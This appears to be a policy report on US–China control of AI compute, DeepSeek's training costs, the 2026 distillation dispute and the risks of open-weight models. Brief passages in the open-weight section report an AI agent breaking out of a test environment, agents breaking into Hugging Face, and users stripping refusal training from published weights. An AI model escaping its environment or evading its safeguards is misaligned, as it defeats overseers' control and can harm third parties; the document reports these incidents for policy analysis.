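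If the company paid between $15,000 and $25,000 for each H100-equivalent, it bought between 190,000 and 320,000. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by all routes through 2025, with a lower bound of 290,000. The company could have accounted for much of that total, but its purchases alone are not evidence that any of its chips left Malaysia.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose the processors they import and the power they use, The Vanguard USA reports. Comparing the two figures can help reveal diversion, because a company that imported 50,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 10,000 may have sent the rest elsewhere. American officials have reportedly also hidden trackers in some shipments.

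Once smuggled chips reach a Chinese data centre, neither Malaysia nor the United States can do much about them. Only Beijing can limit them, as with the rest of China's compute. Smuggling therefore shifts some control from the United States to China, but one of the two countries still controls the chips.

### Whose jurisdiction

Most American chips in the Gulf and Southeast Asia are partly under American jurisdiction, to an extent that depends on who owns and uses them.

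| Where the compute is | Who can stop its use at once | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|
| American company's data centre abroad | the company, or the host government by force | give the company orders |
| Stargate UAE | G42, the UAE government, or OpenAI for its own work | order OpenAI to leave and stop supplying G42 |
| Local company in Malaysia that rents to Chinese developers | the company or the Malaysian government | refuse chips and threaten trade penalties |
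| Smuggled chips in China | the owner or the Chinese government | almost nothing |

Beijing has no comparable power over chips abroad, but it can regulate Chinese developers that rent them. An agreement that limits what developers may train or release would therefore apply wherever they rent chips, as long as each government enforces it on its own firms. This helps the frontier-duopoly argument, since OpenAI would be subject to American law in Abu Dhabi and Moonshot to Chinese law in Malaysia.

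An agreement that limits compute would need the cooperation of the host countries. If the United States promised to stop building large clusters, Beijing would want to know what American companies were building in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would have to let someone check. If China made the same promise, Washington could learn a good deal about rented chips from the licence applications it receives. Beijing would have no such records for the Gulf, so it would have to trust American reports or persuade the Emiratis to share theirs. This would make it easier for the American side to cheat.

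American control would strengthen if G42 became an American company before its approval expires in April 2027, although the chips would still be on Emirati land. A court ruling that the Commerce Department cannot regulate rented computing time would weaken American control, and Chinese chips could weaken it much more. Washington would have less power over a Malaysian data centre that ran on Huawei processors, but Huawei makes too few chips to export many. If it could export more, Beijing would gain the same kind of power over foreign data centres that Washington has now.

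## DeepSeek and the cost of catching up

Enough compute exists outside the United States and China to train a strong model, so other countries may mainly lack the skill to use it well. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer set up by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known example of a firm that came close to the leaders with far fewer chips. If firms elsewhere can do the same, the frontier may not stay limited to those two countries.

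### What the V3 run cost

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many standard tests, by DeepSeek's own measurements. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took less than two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls.

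The training run used 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied that by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get its well-known figure of $5.576 million. The company used its own cluster, so the figure is an estimate of what the run would have cost at rental prices.

DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. Buying 2,048 chips at, say, $25,000 each would have cost about $51 million, nine times the stated figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers, some of which it shares with High-Flyer, had cost about $1.6 billion. DeepSeek therefore had few chips compared with OpenAI or Google, but far more than a typical start-up or university.

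DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). The paper also compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on the better H100, 11 times as many as V3's final run, so that run was cheap even by the standards of its time.

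Much of the saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A conventional model of the same size would use all of them and do about 18 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek also did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which take less time and memory than longer ones. It kept its chips calculating while they exchanged data, which made up for the H800's slow connections.

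All of this was consistent with what researchers already knew. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. This match makes the reported hours more believable, though it can't confirm them. It also suggests that skilled engineers elsewhere could do the same.

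### How DeepSeek made R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models about four months earlier.

DeepSeek began with the base version of V3 and trained it on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics questions and coding tasks. It used reinforcement learning, in which the program rewarded correct answers in the right format and training made the rewarded behaviour more likely. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to check its own work and try other strategies without any human-written examples of reasoning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). But its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

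To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes:

1. The model learned from a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. DeepSeek generated many answers, kept the good ones and trained the model on them, together with material that did not involve reasoning.
4. A further round of reinforcement learning covered all kinds of requests and rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

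The $5.576 million excludes R1. It also excludes some of the work behind V3, because DeepSeek used outputs from an early R1-series model to teach V3 some of its reasoning skills.

### V4 and the government tests

DeepSeek previewed its next major model, V4, in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, judged the strongest version, V4 Pro, to be similar to OpenAI's GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then two months old.

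The results differ mainly because of the choice of tests. On three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI also used two tests that developers could not have trained on. In one, models rewrite programs in another programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. The other measures abstract reasoning, and V4 Pro scored 46% against 79% for GPT-5.5. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look weak.

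CAISI combined the tests with a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the chance of success. V4 Pro scored 800 points for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of success, so the eight-month gap between the models means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

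CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects it of having a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, whereas the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant. But CAISI's results did not all go against DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven tests. An earlier CAISI report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

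DeepSeek is no longer clearly the leading Chinese developer. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skills used in cyberattacks and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. NIST, which houses CAISI, later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

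| Model | Released in 2026 | Tester | Skills tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | DeepSeek | general | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April | CAISI | general | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | CAISI | general | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | AISI | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | August | NIST | cyber, possibly others | about 4 months |

### Does DeepSeek confirm the duopoly?

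People draw opposite conclusions about the frontier-duopoly argument from this record. On one reading, DeepSeek confirms the argument because it showed that China could build models near the frontier, without which Beijing would have little to offer in talks about them. Other Chinese firms soon joined DeepSeek near the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, also describes a wider group of Chinese developers matching DeepSeek's advances.

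On the other reading, DeepSeek undermines the duopoly argument. If 2,048 second-rate chips were enough to build a model like DeepSeek's, many countries could build one. The roughly 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would make more than a thousand clusters of that size.

Few countries other than the US and China have come close to the frontier so far. France's Mistral trained Large 3 on more and better chips than DeepSeek used for V3, yet no French model was near the frontier in August 2026. South Korea's Motif 3 is the only model from outside the US and China that has probably come within a year of the frontier. Motif 3 lags by about six months or more, similar to the lag CAISI found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although the tests differ.

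In the 20 months after V3 came out, one country, South Korea, probably repeated what DeepSeek had done. South Korea has large technology companies and a government programme that supplies chips, so its case hardly shows that any firm with a small cluster can follow closely. Mistral's case suggests that chips for the final training run are not the main obstacle. DeepSeek also had chips for experiments and a team that had already tried parts of the design in an earlier model, V2.

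Keeping up with the frontier is harder than reaching a level the leaders passed long ago. Matching V3 would be much easier in 2026 than building it was for DeepSeek in 2024, and a terrorist group may not need the newest model.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Reaching a given result in AI costs less over time because better algorithms need less computation and better chips make computation cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed for one standard level of accuracy in image recognition halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, while the amount of computation that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Together, these figures imply that the cost of reaching that accuracy fell by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

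Actual price drops in two cases suggest a similar rate. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or almost fourfold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that, a fall of just over threefold a year.

Followers can also read about methods that others paid to discover. Leading American developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. DeepSeek, by contrast, described its methods in its papers on V3 and R1, which a laboratory in Seoul or Paris can use as easily as one in Beijing. DeepSeek also published the weights of both models, so followers can skip much of the training.

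#### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe what falling costs do to the distance between rich and poor developers. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer invests and how efficiently it turns money into performance. Rising efficiency has two effects:

- The access effect is that a fixed level of performance needs a smaller investment, so more developers can reach it.
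- The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys higher performance, so the richest developers can go further than before.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears in a model that cost $100 million to train. The table shows the cost of reaching the same level in later years if that cost falls threefold or sixfold a year.

| Years after the first model | Cost with a threefold yearly fall | Cost with a sixfold yearly fall |
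|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $77,000 |

A developer with a smaller budget waits log(100 million ÷ budget) ÷ log(factor by which the cost falls each year) years. With $10 million, it waits 25 months at the threefold rate and 15 months at the sixfold rate. A group with $1 million waits a little over four years at the threefold rate and about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate, so governments have over a year and a half less to prepare for groups of that size if the faster rate holds.

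V3 itself provides a rough check. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, and 21 months later V3, which was at least as good, had a stated cost of $5.6 million. That implies that costs fell about fivefold a year. But the GPT-4 figure may include work that DeepSeek left out of its own, in which case the true rate was slower.

After 25 months at the threefold rate, when the developer with $10 million reaches the dangerous capability, the leader's $100 million buys what would have cost $1 billion at the start. If both keep their budgets constant, the smaller developer stays 25 months behind indefinitely. But leaders have raised their spending, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that they double it every two years. At that rate, a follower that kept spending $10 million would fall behind by nearly four more months each year.

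The model supports part of the frontier-duopoly argument. The biggest spenders usually discover a dangerous capability first, so overseeing them can prevent the worst harm "at least for a time", as Pilz and colleagues put it. Meanwhile, the leaders could use stronger models for defence, for example to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work for pathogens, because a weaker model could help someone design a toxin that even a better model cannot easily find a cure for.

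The leaders' advantage also shrinks if extra performance stops being useful beyond a certain level. Once a model is good enough to guide someone through an attack, more ability may add little to the danger, so everyone who reaches that level would be about equally dangerous. Some risks also don't depend on the biggest spenders, because specialized models can take much less computation to train. The protein-prediction program AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year.

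#### Why Chinese developers follow faster than the model predicts

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If spending differed by the same ratio, Alibaba would need about three years to catch up through falling costs alone with costs falling threefold a year, or about two years with costs falling sixfold. Yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

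Part of the difference may come from the data, since the compute estimates for both models are speculative and Grok 4's training run was unusually large. Extra compute also brings diminishing returns, so a 33-fold advantage does not produce a 33-fold better model. But the prediction assumes that every developer trains on its own and gains equally from new algorithms. Chinese firms can beat it if they find better algorithms than their rivals or learn directly from the stronger models.

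### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, including any step-by-step reasoning they contain. Developers routinely do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used R1-series outputs to train V3. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

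On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies say that the firms have extracted billions of tokens from these models since at least late 2024, evading regional restrictions and breaking the providers' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and say that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

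The advisory lists which models each company allegedly copied and for what purpose. It accuses Moonshot, for instance, of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. At least part of its account of DeepSeek is wrong. It lists GPT-5 as a source for V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than half a year after both models came out. The agencies may mean later updates that DeepSeek published under the same names, but they also date the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before GPT-5 was released.

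Other American officials have made similar claims. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder sees some support for this in the fact that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on another's answers might well be weak at tasks that the other model refuses to do. But a model trained with less compute could have the same weakness, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, claims more broadly that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

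The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The answers themselves probably cost little. Even at $15 per million tokens, more than three times the price of GPT-5.4 mini, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. DeepSeek would have saved the much larger cost of developing a model that could give those answers.

Ten billion tokens would also be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on that scale cannot explain why the main training run was so cheap. It could matter much more in the last stages, when developers use little data to teach a model to reason, write code or work as an agent. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours on those stages. The accusation, if true, would therefore explain some of the Chinese firms' speed but not their efficient designs.

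China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that firms everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also criticised the use of security agencies on behalf of private companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

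The ministry has a point that distillation is common, and the American agencies concede that the technique is legitimate. Its charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many models for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about evading restrictions and breaking terms of use. The advisory gives names, models and periods, though Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that it contains no evidence. An outsider would need account records or similar data to check those details.

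If distillation explains much of the followers' speed, Washington could slow them down without Beijing's help by making American firms guard their models better. The agencies advise firms to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers they give those accounts. But anyone who can send enough questions to a strong model can distill it, including developers in countries outside the talks, and they can copy Chinese models as well as American ones.

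China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. About two weeks later, it announced that the two governments had resumed their AI talks.

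## Open-weight models and the spread of capability

A developer can stop others from distilling its model by closing their accounts. If it publishes the weights, it loses that option because every user then has the model itself. A US–China agreement about a dangerous open-weight model therefore has to take effect before the model comes out.

### What publication ends

A large model's weights are files of a few hundred gigabytes, about as much as a laptop can store. Anyone who downloads them can copy them, share them and run the model with no connection to the developer. The seller of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, and the copies can run on private systems that nobody monitors.

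Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and that training remains in the published weights. But users can change the weights, and AISI says they can often reverse refusal training easily. Some recent Chinese models refuse little to begin with. CAISI found that the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with exploits and cyberattacks "without pushback" in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

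Changing a model's weights can also add abilities. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training, according to its web page for *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation with enough chips and skill could have tried similar training. A safety test before release does not measure abilities added afterwards.

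Withdrawing a model after publication does little to stop its spread. Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers released the image generator before anyone discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, copies still circulate even though the model was later taken off its original site.

Publishing a model's weights also matters if an AI agent gets out of control. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it was running them. If a similar agent ran on a published model, only the person who started it or the owner of the computers could shut it down. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

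### What a user still needs

Running an open-weight model takes far fewer chips than developing one. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored as 8-bit numbers, they would fill the memory of four H100s, and the model needs additional memory to run. A rented server with eight H100s would be enough, and would cost about $380 a day at $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips.

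Export controls hardly affect a user of this kind. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, about 750 H100s, would allow more than 90 such servers. The two countries' control of compute therefore matters a great deal while a model is being trained but much less once its weights are public.

Users may eventually not even need a server. A 2025 study in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

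The user also needs some skill, because the models cannot yet do everything alone. An attack on AISI's simulated company network of about 20 machines takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulation also had no staff trying to stop the attack, as a real company might.

Attackers already use open models. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson write. In August, researchers at another company, Dream, found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

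To cause physical harm, a user needs materials, a laboratory and practical experience, none of which come with the weights. Models can help with the knowledge, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Any country can still regulate who buys dangerous materials on its territory, whether or not it takes part in the US–China talks.

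### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured the lag between open and closed models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which no available model was clearly better. The lag averaged four months.

The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November 2025, so it was at least five months behind by the stricter rule.

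Epoch AI thinks its estimate of a four-month gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on improving their scores on public ones. The leading American companies also don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public with private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If that applies to Epoch AI's estimate, the gap is nearly eight months. However, people who run private tests often use copies of Chinese models hosted by other companies, which may perform worse than the originals.

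AISI tested cyber skills separately with 70 short tasks, giving models five attempts at each. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest normally require ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

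AISI warns that its figures cover only cyber skills and do not support conclusions about other abilities. Open models' lag in giving advice on pathogens could be shorter or much longer. AISI also says its results cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Later results do not show clearly whether the lag is shrinking, because the tests and the rules for matching models differ. On Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind in October 2026, compared with the four months that CAISI's comparison implied for GLM-5.2. AISI found a narrower gap in 2026 than in 2025, but Epoch AI's general measure rose to four months from an average of three between January 2023 and October 2025. Most of the recent estimates are between four and seven months, and the bias of public tests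 suggests that the lag in general ability is in the upper part of that range.

### Who publishes the strongest open models

Chinese companies publish the most capable open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and Kimi K3 then outperformed it on cyberattack tests. GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. American companies also publish weights, but usually for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's general index, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6, and Google publishes the small models in its Gemma family. Outside the two countries, France's Mistral is the developer best known for open models.

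Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world, and DeepSeek's are particularly popular with hackers, according to Ding and Anderson. GLM-5.3 Flash quickly became popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, before Z.ai had confirmed developing it. Download figures are a poor guide to how many people use a model, because a company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, and an automated system may fetch the same files every day.

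### A dangerous capability, month by month

Suppose an American company releases a closed model in month 0 that can break into power grid control systems with little expert help. The table shows when an open-weight model would match it at each measured lag, and what the two governments might have done by then.

| Lag | Source of the estimate | Open-weight equivalent | What the governments could do before then |
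|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI for general ability, AISI for short cyber tasks | month 4 | send an alert and compare test results |
| 6–7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index | month 6 or 7 | hold two rounds of talks and perhaps agree that developers will hold back similar models |
| 10 months | upper end of AISI's range for 2025 | month 10 | perhaps also turn the agreement into national rules |

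The last column assumes that the governments move as fast as they did in 2026, when the first session of their dialogue came about four months after the leaders agreed to it and the second was due two months later. At that pace, negotiators who began in month 0 would hold their first session in month 4, just as the open version appeared.

A rule agreed in advance would work much faster. The governments could decide now that developers will not publish the weights of any model that passes a set test of its ability to attack power grids. After an American alert in month 0, Beijing would know what to look for in the models its companies were training and could apply the rule before any of them came out. However, Chinese companies might also learn from the alert which abilities were worth pursuing.

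If every American and Chinese developer held back, a laboratory in a third country would catch up in perhaps two to eight months. Grid operators could use that time to repair their systems, but only if they knew which flaws to fix and could fix them quickly.

A published security patch can help attackers, because anyone can study it to find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Power-grid operators often take far longer than a browser company to install updates, so a few months' delay might protect Firefox users but still leave many power stations exposed.

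Claude Mythos Preview is a partial test of this timeline. Anthropic released it in April 2026 only to selected organisations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Two months later, AISI's Andrew Strait warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). By that estimate, an open equivalent of Mythos would appear between September and November 2026.

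In October and November, three Chinese developers limited their new releases. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the offensive skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and Alibaba released its new flagship Qwen model without the weights. These decisions may have delayed an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, but the models might have fallen short of it anyway. Other developers also had little chance to learn from Mythos's answers because Anthropic had restricted access to it.

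### Can two governments act before release?

Critics of the frontier-duopoly argument say that open weights make it impossible for any two governments to control misuse. Nobody can withdraw models already released, other people can train them further, and a terrorist group needs only one. The leading open models also follow the closed ones so quickly that negotiators can barely keep up.

Supporters reply that somebody has to build a strong model before anyone can publish it, and that nearly all the companies able to build one are American or Chinese. Governments can therefore act while the weights are still on a company's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that developers lose control once they publish, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

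On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would restrict or ban, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). The ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets.

Large models could also need approval if they meet certain thresholds, including 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

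The training threshold would catch few current models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a tenth of the limit. The leaderboard threshold is stricter in practice. If meeting it is enough by itself, it would have covered Kimi K3, which ranked in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer of 2026.

The draft would still allow open models. A ministry spokesperson said that open-source technologies would get immediate clearance once the developer filed the paperwork, Shivam reports. If officials never refuse, the rule only requires developers to notify them. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, says it is still unclear how the process would work in practice. Weights that are already public and access through websites and apps would be exempt. The rules would thus encourage companies to keep control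 of their best models and sell access to them instead of publishing them.

In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. That supports the idea that Beijing can act before models are released. But Beijing acted without an agreement with Washington, so the episode is weaker evidence that the two countries need a channel for this purpose.

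#### What companies check before they publish

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's cyber skills, then published them before the end of the month. It used the delay to warn organisations about flaws in their systems. Axios reports that Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rated critical or high. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay may have protected the organisations that Z.ai warned, but anyone can now use the model to look for other flaws.

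DeepSeek went further in December 2026 by publishing conditions for future releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers:

- DeepSeek can publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model.
- A model that matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
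- DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model at the global frontier unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek assigns the tier separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model with a mediocre overall score could still be in the highest tier for cyberattacks. DeepSeek also has to test models without its website's safeguards, because people who download the weights will not have those safeguards.

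This policy's weakness is that its first two tiers depend on what other companies have already published. If Z.ai or an American company publishes a model with stronger cyber skills, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one without further analysis. The limit would then rise each time any developer took a bigger risk, and each developer could say that it had added nothing new. CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not only by how far they trail American ones. A joint limit based on capability would not rise when a competitor published a stronger model. The need for such a limit is a better reason for a US–China channel than the concentration of developers, because neither government can set the limit for the other country's companies.

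Such a limit requires reliable tests, and Chinese developers have published few results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety tests for only 3.6%, or about 31, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026). The companies may have run tests they did not publish. Even a careful developer can be surprised, as Z.ai was when GLM-5.3's cyber skills developed faster than it expected. DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines are based mainly on expert judgment.

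Removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is a compromise, because the company can still publish the model. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". He thinks no current method eliminates the risk. Someone else could also restore some of the missing skills by training the model further.

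A US–China agreement on releases would also need to deal with developers in other countries. In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include France's Mistral and India's Sarvam, to develop open frontier models. The project could bring such developers closer to the frontier. Washington would have some say over what the coalition publishes, since the project depends on an American company for research and computing power, but less over a laboratory that started from Chinese weights on chips it already owned.

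### Why both countries publish open models

Open models have helped Chinese firms win customers abroad. They are cheap, and a business can run them on its own computers, adapt them and keep its data private. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that the United States has bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to these cheaper open ones. Releasing open models also suits firms that are short of chips, because customers who download a model supply their own computing power.

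Open-weight models also bring Beijing diplomatic benefits. In July 2026 Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", a message that appeals to governments that cannot build their own models. CNAS sees a strategic benefit too, since the Communist Party gains leverage over countries that depend on Chinese AI. An agreement with Washington to close the best models would put both benefits at risk.

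Xi's speech did not promise to publish everything. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was the need to "ensure security and controllability". Chinese policy regularly names both openness and security as aims, and Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft suggests that Beijing wants most models to remain open while reserving the power to hold back a few.

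American officials blame Chinese open models for security risks, but their own policy treats openness as an advantage. One aim of the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan is to encourage open models. Nvidia also supports openness, because it sells more chips when more people run their own models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but does not cover open ones. Washington would have to fill that gap before it could credibly ask Beijing to review Chinese open models.

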